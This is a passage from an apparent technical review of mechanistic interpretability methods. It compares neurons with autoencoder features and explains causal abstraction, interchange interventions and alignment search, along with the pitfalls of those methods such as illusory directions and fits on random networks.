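Mueller and colleagues prefer directions to neurons for explaining behaviour. They cite 2025 work by a team led by Samuel Marks, who co-wrote the survey. Marks's team reported that circuits made of autoencoder features reached higher faithfulness with fewer units than circuits made of neurons. They also tried to stop a classifier from using gender when it predicted people's professions from their biographies. Switching off autoencoder features removed the bias much more effectively than switching off neurons.

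A 2025 comparison by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues is less favourable to autoencoders. It found that supervised directions worked significantly better than autoencoder features for steering a model, which means changing its activations to push its output towards a chosen concept. A simple example of a supervised direction is the average activation on texts that contain the concept minus the average on texts that do not.

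These results are compatible, since Marks's team compared autoencoder features with neurons and Wu's team compared them with other directions. Wu's result also does not contradict the survey's advice, because a supervised method needs someone to name the concept first. But the result suggests that anyone who already knows the concept should start with labelled examples.

The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and others published in 2025, gives a more direct reason to doubt that autoencoder features are generally better mediators than neurons. One of its two tracks compares how well different mediators and search methods locate a named variable. On that track, supervised alignment search did best, and autoencoder features did no better than neurons. The benchmark measures only faithfulness and sparsity, so autoencoder features could still be easier to understand.

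### The return to neurons in 2026

None of the survey's worked examples recommends starting with neurons or attention heads. Mueller and colleagues write that these are often not the best place to start when computing power is not a serious limit, because there are many of them and they are often hard to interpret. Research published in 2026 challenges the claim that they are often hard to interpret. It also challenges the finding by Marks's team that neuron circuits need more units than circuits of autoencoder features.

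Arora and colleagues re-examined that finding with a grammar benchmark from the same team. Its prompts are unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which a model should continue with "have" rather than "has". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 sentence pairs to choose a circuit in the language model Llama 3.1 8B and 40 other pairs to test it.

The answer depended on which numbers Arora and colleagues counted as neurons. An MLP block expands its input into a longer list of activations, passes each through a non-linear function separately, and then mixes them into a shorter vector. Earlier comparisons with autoencoders had used the coordinates of that shorter vector. When Arora and colleagues used the activations before the mixing, the circuits were about a hundred times smaller. They suggest that individual activations are meaningful at that point because the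 non-linear function acts on each one separately.

They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, a gradient method that needs only one backward pass. With both changes, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the autoencoder features. The team used RelP to choose the neurons but tested them by intervening on the original model, which meets Bau's standard. The result undercuts the survey's claim that neuron circuits are less sparse, at least for this task. It also supports the survey's larger thesis, since changing the unit and the search method reversed the conclusion. Mueller and colleagues had called the coordinates at both places "neurons", though they acknowledged in a footnote that neurons in different places often encode different kinds of features.

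A second experiment tested what particular neurons do. The chat version of the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, which requires getting from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin. Arora and colleagues traced 257 influential neurons, picked out 23 whose descriptions seemed meaningful, and sorted these into six groups. Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing any other group except the one labelled "state" also changed the top answer. Across 50 such questions, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead. These are strong causal results, but the team had selected the neurons by hand.

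In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire made a much broader claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, estimating that about 90 per cent of neuron "poles" in the model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs. Each neuron's positive and negative activations count as separate poles. Cammarata attributes much apparent polysemanticity to neurons expanding from their original job to related ones. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself".

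Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The percentages come from preliminary audits of what makes neurons fire, and they depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job. They are evidence about readability, gathered by inspection, and do not measure how much the model relies on the job an auditor has named.

Anthropic's research on neurons, published on 23 November, also looked at their outputs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used the "J-lens" to interpret what each neuron adds to the network. The lens comes from a technique that Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) developed in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* to reveal concepts a model is ready to put into words. One neuron adds "John" for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John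 the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel.

Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of sampled cases. This figure depends on reading the outputs correctly and on judging which concepts are unrelated. The figure also doesn't rule out that a neuron contributes different concepts on different occasions, which would still make the neuron unselective over a whole dataset.

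Both groups also ran interventions. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model divided into "experts", sub-networks of which only some process each token. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the active experts' neuron activations raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. The model therefore depends mainly on strong activations, which makes neurons easier to study but doesn't show that descriptions of them are correct.

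Another of their experiments comes closer to testing the descriptions. AI agents wrote a short description of a neuron, and a second model used it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. When the neuron was firing strongly, these predictions repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage from switching it off. The descriptions were also 95 per cent accurate at telling passages that activate a neuron from random text, but this shows only that they capture when it fires.

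Shone and Dunlap tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off and by moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), they report that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

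Goodfire's sparsity figures come from a single model. In a reply on the forum LessWrong, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested how far they generalise. The reply measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to hold the rise in error to the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons kept rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more. Arora's figure of 200 neurons is consistent with this, because those neurons explain one narrow grammatical choice rather than everything the model predicts. But the larger counts show that a model can be hard to understand as a whole even if its individual neurons are readable.

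The survey's rating of neurons now looks too low for two of its goals. Neurons are competitive for steering, and on at least one benchmark they explain a behaviour as sparsely as autoencoder features do, without the need to train a second network. It is less certain that most neurons are understandable. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to check Cammarata's 90 per cent estimate, but agreement about labels would still be evidence from inspection. A causal check would have to apply Tigges and colleagues' test with predicted activations to a broad sample of neurons, and measure how much of the model's performance the labels can restore.

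## Causal abstraction: testing what a part represents

A large indirect effect shows that a part of a network matters to an answer, but not what that part represents. When Bau's swap at layer 12 made GPT-J answer "trumpet", the swapped vector might have encoded Miles Davis or just the idea of a trumpet player. Mueller and colleagues accept that finding influential components is not enough to understand a mechanism. Researchers also have to propose what each component represents and test that proposal.

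Causal abstraction turns a claim about what a part of a network represents into predictions. The researcher draws a causal graph with a few named variables and proposes which part of the network corresponds to each one. The graph is a causal abstraction of the network if intervening on a part always has the same result as intervening on the matching variable.

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed the test for neural networks in papers from 2020 and 2021. In their basic experiment, the interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a base input but gives one part the value it takes on another input, the source. The researcher then makes the same swap in the causal graph and compares the two outputs. The swap in the network is activation patching, but here the graph specifies in advance what the patched network should output.

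Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of these swaps on which the network and the graph give the same output. A network can do its task perfectly and still score below 100 per cent if it doesn't reach its answers in the way the graph describes. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, describe a small network that outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are true, and is right on all four combinations of inputs. The graph has two intermediate variables, and there are 16 ordered pairs of base and source, which makes 32 swaps. The network's output differs from the graph's on six of them, so its accuracy is 81.25 per cent.

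### Swapping the carry in a sum

Mueller and colleagues illustrate the idea with addition. They hypothesize that a network adds the ones digits, adds the tens digits and tracks a carry. In their diagram, changing the carry should turn an answer of 21 into 11.

In 14 + 7, the ones digits add up to 11, so the network should write 1 and carry 1. The tens digits add up to 1, and the carry makes that 2, which gives 21. In 13 + 5, the ones digits add up to 8 and the carry is 0. A researcher who thinks a certain activation holds the carry can test this by copying it from the run on 13 + 5 into the run on 14 + 7. If the researcher is right, the tens digit should fall to 1 while the ones digit stays at 1, so the network should answer 11.

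| Answer after the swap | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| 11 | The activation acts as the carry |
| 21 | The activation is not the carry, or another part also supplies it |
| 18 | The swap brought over the ones digit of 13 + 5, or its whole answer |
| 64 | The swap disrupted the calculation in some other way |

A researcher who measured only the fall in the probability of 21 could find the same large indirect effect for 11, 18 and 64, even though only 11 supports the hypothesis.

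The choice of source also matters. With 13 + 5, an answer of 18 could come from moving the whole answer or just the carry and the ones digit. Using 43 + 5 separates these possibilities, because moving the whole answer would give 48, while moving the carry and the ones digit would still give 18. Moving only the carry would give 11 with either source.

One correct prediction is weak evidence, so the researcher needs to test many pairs, including some where the answer should not change. The carry in 26 + 5 is also 1, so copying it into 14 + 7 should leave the answer at 21. Copying a carry of 1 into 13 + 5 should change the answer from 18 to 28.

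### Finding a variable that many neurons share

The carry may not sit in any single neuron. Distributed alignment search, which Geiger and colleagues developed later, looks for it in combinations of neurons:

1. Choose a layer and decide how many coordinates the variable may occupy.
2. Run the network on the base and source inputs and save both activation vectors.
3. Apply a rotation R to both vectors, which re-expresses them in new coordinates without losing information.
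4. Replace the chosen coordinates of the base vector with those of the source vector.
5. Rotate the result back, put it into the base run and let the network finish.
6. Compare the answer with the graph's prediction, adjust R to reduce the error, and repeat with other pairs.

Training changes only the rotation, not the network. The researcher then measures interchange intervention accuracy on pairs that played no part in the training.

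Suppose the sum of two neurons encodes the carry and their difference encodes something else. On the base input the neurons are at 3 and 1, so their sum is 4 and their difference is 2. On the source input both are at 1, so the sum is 2 and the difference is 0. The search should take the sum from the source and keep the difference from the base, which sets the neurons to 2 and 0. Copying only the first neuron from the source would change the difference as well as the sum, and copying only the second would have no effect because it is at 1 on both inputs.

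If the accuracy is poor, Mueller and colleagues point out, the search does not show what is wrong with the hypothesis.

### Which idea is the foundation?

Mueller and colleagues start from mediation analysis. They use the indirect effect to measure a part's influence and treat interchange intervention accuracy as an additional measure for studies that test a hypothesis. They describe alignment search as a way to optimise the result of a mediation analysis.

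*Causal Abstraction: A Theoretical Foundation for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) reverses the order by starting with a general theory of when one causal model is an abstraction of another and treating activation patching, causal tracing and mediation analysis as special cases. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) instead lists abstraction and mediation as two strands of research.

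Mediation could be a special case of causal abstraction. Suppose replacing one mediator's value always gives the same output as replacing the whole input. The graph "input → mediator → output" then predicts every such swap correctly, so it is an abstraction of the network. If the mediator carries only some of the effect, the graph needs another arrow straight from input to output.

Causal mediation analysis and causal abstraction use the same swaps and outputs, so it matters little which is called the foundation. They differ in what researchers record. Mediation analysis measures the size of an effect and needs no theory of what the part represents, so it suits an early search. Interchange intervention accuracy, used in causal abstraction, counts only whether the final answer matches the prediction, so a swap that moves the output halfway to the predicted answer scores zero. The main risk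 in treating all patching as abstraction is that readers may think a study has tested what a part represents when it has tested only the part's effect on the output.

### Flexible maps can fit untrained networks

A high score is convincing only if a wrong hypothesis would score low. Alignment search uses a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map between activations and variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that with unrestricted maps, almost any algorithm is an abstraction of almost any network that solves the same task.

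Their proof assumes that different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, and that some activation at each layer can produce any given output. It also assumes a countable set of inputs and a network with enough neurons, in the right order, to match the algorithm's variables. Roughly speaking, the activations then identify the input completely. A sufficiently complicated map can use that information to compute the algorithm's answer and select an activation that makes the network output it. The researcher then credits the network with a computation that the map performs, which is the same problem as with probes that memorise their task.

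The team also tested how far this happens in practice, using a small network trained to decide whether, among four items, the first two match each other if and only if the last two do. With rotations as the map, accuracy fell sharply at the third layer, which seemed to show where the network kept the intermediate comparisons. With a flexible invertible neural network as the map, accuracy was nearly perfect at every layer, so it no longer pointed to a location. The flexible map also reached over 80 per cent accuracy on a network with random weights.

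Another experiment tested Pythia, a family of language models, on sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has one intermediate variable, the order in which the names appear. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task. But the flexible map reached 100 per cent on untrained models of every size.

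These results do not show that every hypothesis will pass. In the matching task, an algorithm that copied the first item stayed at about 50 per cent with every kind of map, probably because even the flexible one was too small. The name-order maps also failed when the team trained them on one set of names and tested them on another, as one would expect if the maps had memorised details of particular names.

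Sutter and colleagues suggest using linear maps where there is reason to think the network encodes the variable linearly. As the largest Pythia model trained, the accuracy of linear maps roughly followed the model's ability at the task, which is encouraging. But the team could not turn this into a formal argument, and linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did. Linear maps would also miss variables encoded nonlinearly, and for those the team recommends examining how accuracy rises with the complexity of the map. Testing on new names seems the most useful safeguard because it directly checks for memorisation.

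### When a direction works for the wrong reason

Restricting the search to linear maps does not remove every problem. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a network with three hidden neurons that simply copies its input x to its output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 2·h₂ + h₃

The input affects the output through h₃. The neuron h₁ varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The neuron h₂ never varies, although changing it could affect the output.

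Suppose we patch along a direction that gives equal weight to h₁ and h₂, from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The patch must raise the sum of h₁ and h₂ from 1 to 5, so it adds 2 to each. The neurons become 3, 2 and 1, and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction passes the interchange test for carrying x, even though h₁ and h₂ contribute nothing to the output in the unpatched network.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small, on the task where the model has to choose between "Mary" and "John". They used alignment search in two places to find directions for the order of the names. One was the MLP block of layer 8, which earlier research had found to contribute little to the task. The other was the running sum that passes from layer 8 to later layers. They measured the percentage by which each patch closed the gap between the model's scores for the right and wrong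 names. Anything above 100 per cent reversed the model's average preference.

| What the team patched | Gap closed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in the MLP block | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the part that cannot affect the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole MLP block | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the running sum | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the part that the name-copying heads do not read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
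| Whole running sum | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The direction in the MLP block closed almost half the gap, even though replacing the whole block slightly widened it. Removing the part of the direction that could not affect the output eliminated most of the direction's effect. The direction in the running sum passed both checks. The team recommends these checks to anyone who finds a promising direction.

The same mechanism may explain why ROME can edit a fact at almost any layer. Makelov and colleagues showed that, in many middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is roughly equivalent to intervening along one direction in an MLP block. Such an intervention can change the output through a pathway the model normally doesn't use, whether or not the block stores the fact.

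Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the check can also reject good directions. In the toy network, h₃ clearly carries the input, but when Wu's team removed the part of the h₃ direction that cannot affect the output, patching along the remainder gave 1.8 instead of 5.

That figure depends on a scaling choice. Makelov's team rescales the remainder to unit length, and rescaling here restores the full answer of 5. It also gives 5 for the misleading direction, because only one direction can affect the toy network's single output. The toy network therefore cannot show whether the check works. In GPT-2 small the block has 768 outputs, so the check can distinguish between directions.

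Wu and colleagues also argue that flipping at most 4.2 per cent of answers means the search found nothing. They report about 85 per cent in their own study of a larger model, Alpaca. Makelov and colleagues respond to this kind of objection in their original paper by arguing that several components usually contribute to the same task, so one that closes half the gap is important even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

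Wu's team is right that nobody should present a direction with 4.2 per cent accuracy as the variable in a causal graph. But low accuracy does not explain why one direction has an effect that the whole block lacks, so Makelov's warning still holds. The two groups did not disagree by much, and Geiger, who co-wrote the reply, also co-wrote the 2024 conference version of Makelov's paper.

### Several explanations for one network

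In the toy network, two different directions each appear to carry x. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this problem by searching small networks exhaustively. According to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), they found many incompatible explanations for the same behaviour, even in random networks. Many remained after they kept only faithful circuits with no unnecessary parts. Preferring simple explanations therefore does not always narrow the options to one.

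The title of *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the researchers had run thousands of comparisons without correcting for chance. The paper includes a similar demonstration with 300 film-review sentences and a BERT model with random weights. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple probe could partly predict this from the activations.

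Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the weak correlations, but it does not help when several explanations really do fit equally well. Interchange interventions separate explanations better than switching parts off does, because they test more specific predictions. But they score one hypothesis at a time, and an incompatible hypothesis could also score high.

The paper's simplest remedy is to repeat the whole analysis on randomised versions of the network. Twenty are enough for a basic significance test. If the real network scores higher than all of them, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 0.05. This comparison would have revealed the problem with the perfect scores on untrained Pythia models. The paper calls it a low bar, since a trained network can beat random ones and still have several rival explanations. It therefore also asks researchers to report the uncertainty in their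 scores, to look for interventions where the rival explanations predict different results, and to publish all the surviving explanations if they cannot narrow them down.

### What an intervention allows a researcher to claim

Aaron Mueller returned to this question in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, February 2026). The paper sorts claims using Judea Pearl's "ladder", whose rungs are correlations, the effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a particular case. Evidence from a lower rung does not establish a claim on a higher one.

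Suppose patching some activations makes a model refuse more requests. This shows that the intervention changes refusals on the prompts tested, but not that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompts. It also doesn't show that those activations are *the* refusal mechanism, since other parts might do the same job. Similarly, a direction that makes a model more polite may not be the variable the model itself uses for politeness.

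The team compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the methods behind them and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. This estimate is rough because the team judged strength partly from common verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some writers use loosely.

Joshi and colleagues recommend testing both whether restoring a part brings a behaviour back and whether disabling the part removes the behaviour. They consider even the two tests together only a step towards showing that the part is necessary. They class necessity as a counterfactual claim, and think such claims mostly cannot be verified without carefully controlled data.

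That seems too pessimistic for a single activation, since a researcher can set it to zero, rerun the same prompt and see exactly what the output would have been. Counterfactuals about concepts are harder. In Bau's loan example, rerunning the application with a changed activation answers the woman's question only if that activation represents her sex and nothing else that affects the decision. Interchange interventions can partly test this. If it does, swapping the activation between two women's applications should leave both decisions unchanged, just as swapping one carry of 1 for another should leave a sum unchanged.
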